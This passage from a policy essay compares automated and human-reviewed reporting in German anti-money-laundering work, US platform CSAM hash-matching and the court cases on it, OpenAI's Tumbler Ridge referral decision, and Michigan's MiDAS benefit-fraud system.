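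Parliament then changed the law to require the unit to consult the police, prosecutors and federal intelligence services about its criteria. The unit first set criteria under the new rules in December 2023 and reviewed them with these agencies in May 2024.

The German unit now does, with parliament's approval, something similar to what Bank of America was fined for. There are good reasons to treat the two differently. The unit has to consult the people who use its reports, and it can still search reports in the pool, while the bank's alerts were retired after 13 months. But the bank measured in its tests how many good cases fell below its threshold, and the German unit doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure.

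FIU Deutschland says that its technology strengthens human judgement without replacing it, and that people still assess sensitive cases. This is a fair description for reports that reach an analyst, but only the filter assesses reports that stay in the pool.

### Crying wolf

Filtering is a response to too many reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), Előd Takáts, then an economist at Princeton, asked why banks send so many. His model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which has a small chance of being money laundering.

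1. The bank pays to monitor the transaction and gets a signal that it looks either suspicious or innocent. The signal is usually right but never certain.
2. The bank decides whether to report. A report costs money to produce and can't convey how strong the suspicion is.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, depending on whether it has received a report.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

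The bank will therefore report even a transaction that looks innocent if

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

Suppose that 5% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except the cost of a report.) A transaction that looks innocent then has about a 0.6% chance of being laundering:

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0058

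If the government discovers one in ten unreported cases and the fine is $100,000, not reporting this transaction costs the bank about $58 on average. Filing a report costs about $75, based on FinCEN's paperwork estimate, so the bank doesn't file. It does report transactions that look suspicious, which have a 32% chance of being laundering.

Now the government raises the fine to $1 million. Not reporting an innocent-looking transaction costs the bank $580 on average, so it reports everything. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering falls from 32% to 5%, the same as for a random transaction. The government has more reports but has lost all the information from the bank's monitoring. In the model, society would be better off if the bank didn't monitor or report at all, since that is equally uninformative and cheaper.

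Takáts proposes lower fines, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would charge a bank for diluting everyone else's reports, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. He also concludes, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate harder. A bank that failed to report would be more likely to be caught, so the same fine would deter it more.

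His evidence comes from the United States, where fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s and reports multiplied, but federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. That fits the model, though prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

Italian data fit the model less well. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after the authorities inspected them. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure can evidently make a bank look harder as well as file more defensively. The model allows for this, because in it moderate fines improve reporting and only excessive ones ruin it. Perhaps the pressure on the Italian banks was not yet excessive.

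dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, add a complication with a model of their own. It shows that a system which makes fewer mistakes of both kinds may also deter fewer launderers. If so, the most accurate set of reports isn't necessarily the best one.

### When a report costs a dollar

Takáts warned that technology would probably make reports cheaper and so lead banks to file too many. Automatic filing would have this effect on a large scale. If software can file a report for $1, an expected fine of $58 is more than enough to make the bank report everyone. To prevent this, the government would have to cut the fine from $100,000 to about $1,700.

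But a bank that faces such a small fine may stop monitoring altogether. Takáts shows that a fine can make the bank both monitor properly and report selectively only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of monitoring a transaction, c the cost of a report, α the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the accuracy of the signal. With the numbers above, monitoring may cost up to 7.6 times as much as reporting. That allows $570 per transaction when a report costs $75, but only $7.60 when it costs $1.

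Software makes monitoring cheaper as well as reporting, so the ratio between the two costs may not change much. The accuracy of the signal is a bigger worry, because it depends partly on the investigator who finds out about an insurance policy or a Christmas trade. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% without that investigator, monitoring can cost at most 1.3 times as much as reporting, and it becomes much harder to find a fine that works.

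A fee of about $75 would restore the old cost of a report. Banks sometimes have only weak evidence against a guilty customer, and the fee would also make them hesitate to report in those cases.

Automation also offers another way out because it weakens two of Takáts's assumptions, that a report can't show how strong the bank's suspicion is and that nobody can later check what the bank knew. Software can attach a score to every report and log how it calculated that score. An FIU could then read the highest-scoring reports first, and a supervisor could check whether about 30% of customers with a score of 30% turned out to be launderers. For this to work, banks would need comparable scores, and the authorities would have to find out whether customers were launderers in enough cases to test the scores. A bank that feared fines would also be tempted to give everyone a high score.

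### Ten thousand alerts

An example, again with invented numbers, illustrates how much a reviewer at the bank can help the FIU. Suppose that banks have 10,000 alerts, each about a different customer, and that 500 (5%) are worth pursuing. The FIU has time to read 1,000 reports, at an hour each, and recognises every good case it reads.

In the first arrangement, a reviewer at the bank spends 20 minutes on each alert. The reviewers discard 95% of the alerts about innocent people, but also a fifth of the good cases. They then spend an hour writing each report. They file 400 reports on good cases and 475 on innocent people, and the FIU can read all 875.

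In the second, software files all 10,000 alerts and the FIU reads 1,000 at random. The third is the same except that the FIU's own software picks the 1,000, and its selection includes half of the good cases.

| | Bank staff review | Everything filed, random reading | Everything filed, FIU filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cases found | 400 | 50 | 250 |
| Innocent people reported | 475 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
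| Staff hours at the banks | about 4,200 | almost none | almost none |
| Staff hours at the FIU | 875 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good cases filed but unread | 0 | 450 | 250 |
| Good cases never filed | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Review by bank staff finds the most cases and reports the fewest innocent people, but it takes five times as much work. With those extra hours, the FIU could read about 5,100 of the unsorted reports and find about 255 good cases. The filter finds almost as many in 1,000 hours. It takes the fewest hours per case, at 4, compared with about 13 for bank review and 20 for random reading.

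So filing everything can make sense for a government that cares mainly about the cost per case and has a good filter. But innocent customers are worse off, because the authorities receive reports on 9,500 of them instead of 475.

Much of this harm is avoidable. If the banks ran an equally good filter before filing and sent only the top 1,000 alerts, the FIU would still find 250 good cases, but only 750 innocent people would be in its database. The best argument for filtering at the FIU is that no bank could build an equally good filter, because only the FIU can see reports from all of them.

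The results also depend heavily on how much the FIU can read. If it could read all 10,000 reports, it would find all 500 good cases, including the 100 that the bank's reviewers discarded. Nuthall argues in *Accentuate the positive* that automating work on alerts will be worthwhile only if law enforcement can manage the resulting filings. In Germany in 2025, the number of reports rose by two fifths while the number of analyses fell.

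### What stored reports are good for

The table counts only the cases that the FIU finds at once. Supporters of high volumes would object that an unread report is still in the database, while an alert that a reviewer wrongly closed at the bank may never reach the authorities. In the third arrangement, later searches would have to find 150 of the 250 unread good cases to match the reviewers' 400.

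In February 2024 a bank reported a customer to FIU Deutschland after prosecutors had asked the bank about him. The unit found nothing the authorities didn't already know, so it set the report aside. In July a tax office passed on an anonymous tip, with internal documents and chat logs, about a cryptocurrency platform that had promised high returns.

The unit matched the tip with the old report, then with more than a dozen others about the same circle of people. It traced 44 bank accounts and 8 accounts at crypto exchanges to the main suspect. Authorities in several German states had been running parallel investigations that nobody had been able to connect. No single bank could have seen these connections, and a careful reviewer might reasonably have closed any one of the alerts.

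Joining reports seems increasingly common. The average case that MROS, the Swiss FIU, sends to prosecutors included 1.3 reports in 2021 and 2.2 in 2025, according to a presentation by the unit (MROS, 2026), though some of these reports may have come from the same bank.

Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect them in time. Between 2016 and 2021, criminals set up about 19 million fake online subscriptions and charged them to the credit cards of more than 4.3 million people. The German unit later found the pattern by analysing about 14 million transactions, and police raided suspects in ten countries in November 2025. PayTechLaw notes that several hundred suspicious activity reports already existed, and that the unit's annual report doesn't explain why the fraud could run for years despite them.

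American investigators do use the stored reports. IRS criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the Bank Secrecy Act database in fiscal 2025, and in nearly 80% of their investigations the main subject appeared in at least one SAR. At the FBI, 16% to 40% of investigations in fiscal 2024 were linked to a SAR or a currency transaction report, depending on the crime, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

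These figures show that many suspects appear in the database, but not how useful the reports about them were or how many innocent people also appear there. In about 67% of the tax agency's investigations, the main subject had a currency transaction report, but businesses file more than 20 million of those a year, many of them about shops and restaurants that simply take a lot of cash. To judge how informative a match is, one would have to compare suspects with similar people whom nobody suspects.

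The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that businesses had filed about 167 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked up about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. Through both routes combined, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023 alone.

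Currency reports are a reasonable guide to what automatic filing would produce, because they also involve no judgement about the customer. They may understate how useful automatic reports would be, since a structuring alert, unlike a large cash deposit by itself, is some evidence of a crime.

Nobody could have said in advance which 5% of the reports the police would want, so the unopened 95% weren't necessarily useless. But GAO also calculated that if the $10,000 threshold had kept up with inflation since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Adjusting it this way would have removed at least 90% of the reports every year since 2014. When GAO asked the police in an earlier review about doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report, they feared that less information would harm investigations. The IRS adds that in nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main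 subject had a currency report for less than $20,000.

I think the argument for filing many reports works for those that someone has a specific reason to look for, such as reports about a suspect's accounts. It is a much weaker reason to report everyone who triggers an alert, because the police get an occasional match years later while thousands of innocent people stay on file as suspects without knowing it.

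### Software that files and software that reads

If a bank files reports automatically and the FIU filters them automatically, a report can go through both systems without anyone considering the customer. The FIU's filter adds little as a second check unless it uses information that the bank's system lacked.

Suppose the bank's software reports the restaurant owner for repeated cash deposits without using her loan file. The FIU's filter receives the deposits but not the loan file. If it also gives points for repeated cash deposits, it will rank her report highly for the same reason the bank's software filed it. An analyst who sees that both systems flagged her may take this as confirmation, even though both flags are based on the same evidence.

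The FIU has information that the bank lacks, including other banks' reports and tips from abroad. In 2025 the German unit temporarily stopped suspicious transactions in 106 cases, 55 of which began with information from foreign authorities. But such information mostly makes a customer look worse. A match with another report can bring the restaurant owner's file to an analyst, but only the bank has the insurance certificate that would clear her.

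If nothing matches, the report on her stays in the pool, where it probably does her little harm. The danger arises if, say, police investigate one of her suppliers for tax fraud three years later and a search brings up her name. The first person to read the report would then be an analyst who already has a reason to suspect her, and nobody at the bank would remember the case because nobody there worked on it.

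A filter's mistakes can also be hard to detect. If an FIU trained its software on past prosecutions, the software would learn almost nothing about the good cases it had missed, because prosecutors mostly see the reports that the filter selected. It could go on missing the same kind of crime for years while its results appeared to improve.

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the unread reports, as with the alerts that a bank's software closes. In the filter example, about 2.8% of the 9,000 unread reports are good cases, so a sample of 100 would very probably contain at least one. At an hour per report, reading the sample would take a tenth of the FIU's reading time, and an overloaded unit will be tempted to spend those hours on the top-ranked reports instead.

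## Online platforms that report child abuse images automatically

In the United States, an online platform's software can report a user for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the term that police and platforms now mostly use for child pornography. The report can reach a detective before anyone has opened the reported file, as had already happened by 2015. These reports are the closest thing to automatic filing on a large scale, and courts and researchers have examined what happens to them.

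### A duty to report but not to look

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a platform must report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to the police there.

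Banks must monitor their customers and report what they have "reason to suspect", but the law doesn't require platforms to search for child abuse images. A platform that never scans its users' files will rarely know of anything to report. Most large platforms scan anyway, partly to protect their reputations.

Scanning is voluntary because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government told a platform what to look for, the platform might become its agent, and every scan might then need a warrant. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC itself is part of the government or acts for it. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, NCMEC therefore hesitates even to put advice on good reporting in writing. Defendants argue that platforms are government agents, but the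 Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument about Google in February 2026 (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent*, 2026).

It's less obvious that a company has "actual knowledge" of a file that no employee has opened. This resembles the British question of whether a bank can suspect a customer when no employee does. Platforms report such files anyway. The law firm ZwillGen notes that an appeals court read the reporting duty broadly in *United States v. Lowers* (2026).

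### Matching a known image

Google's process, as two court decisions describe it, works roughly like this:

1. A trained employee looks at an image, decides that it is illegal and puts it in one of four categories, according to the child's apparent age and what the image shows.
2. Software converts the file into a hash value, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and adds this to a list.
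3. Software calculates the hash values of files that users upload and compares them with the list.
4. If one matches, Google reports the user and attaches the file. Sometimes an employee opens the file first, and sometimes nobody does.

Companies also share their lists. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says the center's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash value to the center's shared list. At the end of 2025, that list had 12.1 million entries, and 78 companies used it.

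How often would an innocent file match by accident? Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, cites two estimates of the chance that two different files have the same hash value. One is less than one in a billion, and the other is about one in 9.2 quintillion (9.2 × 10^18). Both sound negligible, but software compares each upload with millions of entries. If the chance were exactly one in a billion, about 1.2% of innocent files would match something on NCMEC's list:

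12,100,000 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.012

Platforms clearly aren't reporting one in every 80 innocent files, so the true chance of an accidental match must be far smaller. Under the second estimate, one would happen about once in 760 billion files.

These estimates apply only to exact copies. Changing a single pixel changes an ordinary hash value, so an offender could avoid detection by cropping the picture. Perceptual hashing solves this problem by giving similar-looking images similar fingerprints. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known example, according to Police1's *CSAM and hash-matching*. A Google tool for videos reports a match if any part of a video resembles part of a known one. Such tools find more illegal files than exact matching does, but a match doesn't guarantee that the two files are the same.

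A classifier, by contrast, is a statistical model that has learned from examples to estimate how likely it is that a new image is illegal. If a father photographs his toddler's rash for a doctor, the photograph's exact hash value won't be on any list because the image is new, but a classifier might well give it a high score. Nobody has judged this image, whereas a match means that a person has already judged the same image or a very similar one. The difference between a medical photograph and a crime may also depend on facts outside the picture.

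In the process Newsom describes, a Google employee reviews a suspicious file if it doesn't match a known image. Google skips this review for files that do match, which a person has already judged. This seems right, although matching can only find abuse that someone has found before, and new images are more likely to show a child who is still in danger.

### Wilson's four attachments

In June 2015 Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails matched images on its list, and it automatically reported him to NCMEC. NCMEC forwarded the files without opening them, and an officer in San Diego looked at all four without a warrant. He described them in detail in an application to search Wilson's email account. This led to a search of his home, and police found a storage device with thousands of illegal images.

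The government relied on the private-search doctrine, under which the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made but may not go further. Two Supreme Court cases set its limits:

- In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received someone else's packages of films by mistake. Employees read the explicit descriptions on the boxes but didn't watch the films. The FBI needed a warrant to screen them.
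- In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. Federal agents could look at the bags without a warrant because they learned nothing that the employees hadn't already learned.

Google's software had compared Wilson's files with its list, but no employee had looked at them. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) thought this was closer to reading the label on a film box. The officer had received only a category for each image. When he opened the files, he learned how many people they showed and what was happening, and confirmed that the images were illegal. He also intruded further on Wilson's privacy, since he was the first person to see the attachments.

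The government replied that a Google employee had once seen the same images in other people's files. Berzon answered that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so police who find papers in one person's house still need a warrant to read another person's identical copies. Even a perfect match would therefore not have removed the need for a warrant.

The court threw out the evidence and Wilson's conviction, which had carried an 11-year prison sentence. A year earlier, a California state appeals court had upheld the search of the same four images.

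### Courts that trust the match

The Fifth Circuit had decided in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) that police need no warrant in this situation. It compared opening a matched file to the chemical test that agents ran on the powder in *Jacobsen*, because both only confirm what someone already suspects. Berzon's objection is convincing because the chemical test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, whereas a picture can reveal faces, a room and much else.

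The Sixth Circuit avoided that comparison in *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the 1976 bank records case of the same name. The court asked whether matching was reliable enough to make the police virtually certain of what they would find. The defendant lost because he hadn't challenged its reliability.

In *Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit took the same side in July 2026 and gave the fullest defence of it so far. Newsom argues that software calculates a hash value from the same ones and zeros that produce the picture, so the value isn't a label that somebody has attached to the file. He also argues that a computer is less likely than a person to confuse two images, and that the police may look at an item more closely than the private party did.

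His account of the technology is better than the film-box comparison, but it doesn't fully answer Berzon. A hash value can establish that two files are identical, but the officer can't learn from it what either file shows. The disagreement is about whether the police must already know the details or need only be sure that the file is illegal.

| Court | Case | Did police need a warrant to open an unviewed match? |
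|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (January 2026) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Left open |

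Gasper argued that only a human can carry out a private search. According to Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?*, the Wisconsin court disagreed and accepted a PhotoDNA match that no Snapchat employee had checked. The court relied on the police's "virtual certainty" about the file. But Courthouse News reported that the court also said it wouldn't matter if PhotoDNA were unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with relying on that certainty.

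Newsom was more careful and, because an employee had reviewed the original image, left open whether a private search requires some human involvement. His decision therefore doesn't settle what happens when a classifier reports a new image that nobody has seen.

In *United States v. Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit considered inexact matches. Pan and Randolph (2026) wrote separate opinions about a man whom Google's video tool had reported 19 times, with about 220 files that no human at Google or NCMEC had looked at. Judge Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match, and she declined to be the first. (The Wisconsin court may already have done so, since PhotoDNA also tolerates small changes.) Judge Randolph would have decided for the police. Google's terms warned users that it would look for such files, and he compared its software to a drug-detection dog, since neither is human.

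Whether terms of service can have this effect is now in dispute. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that people don't give up their privacy just by using a phone in the ordinary way. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) asked the court in October to decide whether accepting a platform's terms allows the police to search a user's files without a warrant. Gasper had petitioned the court in April.

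### What a missing reviewer costs in court

Even in courts that require a warrant, the police can usually get one. The Second Circuit said in *United States v. Maher* that a match may well establish probable cause. In *Johnson*, a magistrate judge found that the detective's application established probable cause without describing any of the videos, though he refused to sign the warrant because he thought the detective didn't need one. Leffer and Sommerer argue that an AI money-laundering alert alone cannot establish probable cause, but a match is much stronger evidence.

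A defendant does not necessarily go free because police lacked a warrant. In *Lowers*, a detective opened at least three files that nobody at Google had viewed. The court held that this was unconstitutional but allowed the evidence, according to Wallentine's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet*. Investigators found the evidence that convicted Lowers about seven months after the detective opened the files, and by then he had agreed to searches and confessed. In *Johnson*, the court allowed the evidence because the detective had relied in good faith on the magistrate judge.

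The main legal consequence of reporting files without human review is therefore extra work for police and judges. Police may open a file without a warrant if a platform employee has already opened it. Otherwise, in much of the country, an officer must write a warrant application explaining how the matching works, and a judge must read it. San Diego's task force now gets a warrant before opening files that no platform employee has viewed.

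### Reports the police can't sort

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a study of the system for the Stanford Internet Observatory, is based on interviews with 66 people from platforms, police forces and other organisations, and a three-day visit to NCMEC. Interviewees valued the CyberTipline highly and said that it leads to arrests and the rescue of children.

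Officers had more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which ones mattered. Even a certain match to an illegal image can reveal very little about the person who uploaded it. For example, two reports might each describe a user who had uploaded one illegal image, and nothing in them would show which would lead nowhere and which would lead to someone who was abusing a child.

Unviewed files make this sorting harder. NCMEC's form has a box where a platform can indicate that it has viewed a file, but platforms often leave this unclear, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. NCMEC then can't open the file, so it can't do a first review for the police, who may also need a warrant to open it.

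Some of these files are memes, meaning illegal images that people share widely out of outrage or as a bad joke. Platforms must still report them, but the form also has a box for marking likely memes. If a platform neither opens the file nor ticks the box, an officer may have to do a lot of work to close a report that had no investigative value.

Meanwhile, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time the police asked for it. The Stanford researchers recommended at least 180 days and preferably a year. Two weeks after they published, the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) became law and extended the period to a year. This was a simple improvement because it gave the police more time without requiring them to read reports faster.

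### 21.3 million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which the public sent only about 170,000. The total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but the campaign group Fight the New Drug notes that NCMEC had begun to bundle reports about viral content. The fall therefore doesn't show that abuse declined.

NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of the 2025 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or because a child was in imminent danger. It classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning they lacked enough information to act on or concerned viral images. More than 10% of companies' reports had too little detail for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened.

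Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports, about one in 19 of the total, after automatically detecting possible CSAM in data for training AI models. The law may well have required Amazon to report the images, but none of the reports contained information that would help the police find an offender or a victim.

Amazon was one of 12 companies that made at least 100 reports and left the location out of more than half of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies over inadequate reports, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI*.

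The lack of a human reviewer doesn't explain all these problems. NCMEC doesn't publish separate figures for reports that an employee had checked, so nobody can compare them with unchecked reports. Missing locations are mostly an engineering problem. An employee who opens an image learns nothing about the user's internet address, while software can add the address to every report if programmed to. The Stanford researchers recommend more automation of this kind. NCMEC says that Amazon, Grindr and X.AI had already improved their reports considerably in early 2026.

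### Why not have someone open every file?

Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. If a reviewer spent five seconds on each image and a minute on each video (both invented figures), opening them all would take about 480,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 256 people. The industry could afford that, so although scanning everything users upload requires automation, cost alone is a weak reason not to open the much smaller number of files that match.

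The better reason is the harm to those 256 people, who would spend their careers watching children being abused. Others would already have viewed much of the material. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years. Each unnecessary viewing also means that another stranger sees the victim being abused.

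If an image is an exact copy of a known one, a reviewer would almost never change the decision to report it. Platforms can also send automatic reports immediately, whereas waiting for a reviewer might delay the few that are urgent. The case for automating these reports is strong. Much of the extra work for the police comes from American search law and from forms that platforms fill in badly.

The case for automatic reporting is weaker for online enticement and child sex trafficking, which Congress added in 2024 to the offences platforms must report. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million. These offences often take place in conversations, and a new conversation has no known copy to match, so a person or a model has to judge what the words mean.

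### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faced such a judgement in June 2025, when its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for conversations about gun violence. People then reviewed the account. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the police. The company banned the user but made no report, because it judged that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for reporting.

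On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI then contacted the Canadian police. It also found that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a case could qualify even without a known target, method or time. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

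The software flagged the right person, but human reviewers decided not to report that person to the police. This is a serious reason not to assume that a reviewer makes a system safer. But the reviewers were applying a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, and the company responded by changing the threshold and keeping the reviewers.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it. OpenAI didn't know this, and the police hadn't seen the conversations. The recipient of a report may have evidence that the sender lacks, which is a reason to report at a lower level of suspicion, as it is for banks.

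People who write about shootings include novelists, players of violent games and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. If platforms reported every flagged conversation, police would receive these people's names along with those of the few who are dangerous, and would have to search millions of words to tell them apart. The public knows about OpenAI's mistake because of what followed, but will never hear about the people its reviewers rightly decided not to report.

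### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks and platforms are private companies that search their customers' data and report what they find to the state. In both fields, a few companies send a large share of the reports. Five platforms sent more than three quarters of the reports NCMEC received from companies in 2025, so one company can change the workload of police forces around the world by changing its settings.

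Platforms and banks can also save money by leaving work to the authorities. A platform that reports a file without opening it leaves an officer to do so, just as a bank that files a report without investigating leaves the investigation to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), which may already have too many reports, as Germany's does.

NCMEC's form already has a field for whether anyone at the company looked at the reported material, and suspicious activity reports need a similar one. But platforms often leave the answer unclear and face few consequences, because the extra work falls on NCMEC and the police. Banks should therefore be unable to submit a report until they have filled in that field.

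The comparison fails because the evidence is different. Possessing a known abuse image is normally a crime, and a match makes it nearly certain that the file is such an image. The restaurant owner's deposits are a crime only if she meant to avoid a report, and software can read the amounts perfectly without establishing why she chose them. Her alert is much more like a classifier's guess about a new photograph, which Google gives to an employee for review.

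Some bank alerts come closer to a match. If the police have confirmed that an account belongs to a fraudster, software can identify every later payment into it with near certainty. The sender may still be a victim, so the match would justify automatically reporting the account but not automatically accusing everyone who paid into it.

The American search cases apply only partly to banks. Bank records have had no Fourth Amendment protection since the 1976 *Miller* decision, so a bank that removes its investigators does not create the warrant problem that Google created in Wilson's case. Berzon pointed out, however, that the Supreme Court has become reluctant to apply that doctrine mechanically to digital records. *Chatrie* shows the same reluctance, though it concerned phone locations and did not overrule *Miller*.

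## Michigan's benefit fraud system with and without human review

No bank seems to have published how often its alerts would be wrong if nobody investigated them. The closest substitute comes from unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to determine who had committed benefit fraud. The software handled some cases alone, and staff took part in others. The state later rechecked both groups and published how often it reversed the fraud findings in each.

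### From a mismatch to a penalty

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud by obtaining too much in benefits through an intentional false statement or omission. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how the agency reached that conclusion:

1. The software compared each person's benefits with the wages that employers reported every quarter. It looked back as far as six years.
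2. If an employer had paid someone in a quarter in which that person also drew benefits, the software flagged a possible fraud. Staff could also open a case, for instance when an employer objected to a claim.
3. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire.
4. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they didn't, the agency's rules treated them as having lied on purpose.
5. The agency demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount (twice if it was under $500) and interest of 1% a month.
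6. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why they had felt entitled to benefits. One of the eight possible answers to the second question was "I needed the money". Under the agency's rules, choosing it counted as fraud, even if the claimant had answered no to the first question. An honest person who had just lost her job could easily have chosen it.

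The comparison of wages was also unreliable. The agency asked employers for weekly figures, but if an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software divided it by 13. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and draws benefits of $362 a week for the other eight. The software spreads her wages evenly:

$6,500 / 13 = $500 a week

She now appears to have earned $500 in each of eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no wages. If she also misses the questionnaire, she owes $2,896 in benefits and $11,584 in penalties.

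The cook is invented, but the agency found that Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, had earned exactly $733.45 in every one of 13 weeks in 2014. It demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. (Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency while she was bankrupt, which is some evidence against her, though people in that position have other reasons to settle.)

The questionnaire was easy to miss. The email notice told people only to check their online accounts and didn't mention fraud, and many of them had stopped drawing benefits long before. When the post office returned letters, the agency kept writing to the same address. Some claimants were also careless. Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the case is named, admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. But ignoring an email isn't evidence that someone lied about her wages a year earlier.

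### Two error rates

The state finished its recheck in August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty but had not appealed.

| | Software resolved the case | Software passed the case to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
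| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (calculated) | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

News reports usually give 93% as the reversal rate for the automatic findings. That figure comes from a first round of checks in 2016, in which the state reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The Associated Press (2017) attributed the percentage to Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the review. The later figure of 85% is better to compare with the 44% because it covers many more cases and both come from the same recheck. If the larger total includes the first round, the state reversed about 74% of the automatic findings it checked afterwards.

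A reversal overturned the finding of fraud but didn't necessarily clear the claimant's debt. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. The distinction mattered to claimants because a finding of fraud usually multiplied the debt by five.

A reversal also did not prove that the claimant was honest. The examiners overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, and some of those people had surely lied. The percentages therefore measure the share of accusations the agency couldn't support. A bank needs only a reason to suspect a customer to file a report, and wages that overlap with benefits are a fair reason to ask questions. Many of the reversed cases would count as reasonable suspicions by that lower standard.

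### What did the staff add?

Cases involving a person had half the error rate of the others, but human involvement may not have caused the difference. The cases weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Suppose that the recheck reversed every finding based on silence and 40% of all other findings, regardless of who had made them. Suppose also that silence accounted for 75% of the automatic findings but only 7% of those that involved staff. (These percentages are invented.) The reversal rates would then be:

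- Automatic: 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 40% = 85%
- With staff: 0.07 × 100% + 0.93 × 40% ≈ 44%

These match the published rates, although in this example the staff prevented no errors. The real mix is unknown, but the court quotes a federal report which found that most of the fraud cases its reviewers examined were automatic findings against people who hadn't returned the questionnaire. The published rates could also understate how much investigators helped, if the software passed them the hardest cases.

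In many cases the staff could do little good. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, explains that employees could decide a case using the same "logic trees" (chains of if-then rules) as the software. If the rule was that silence proved intent, an employee who followed it reached the same result as the software.

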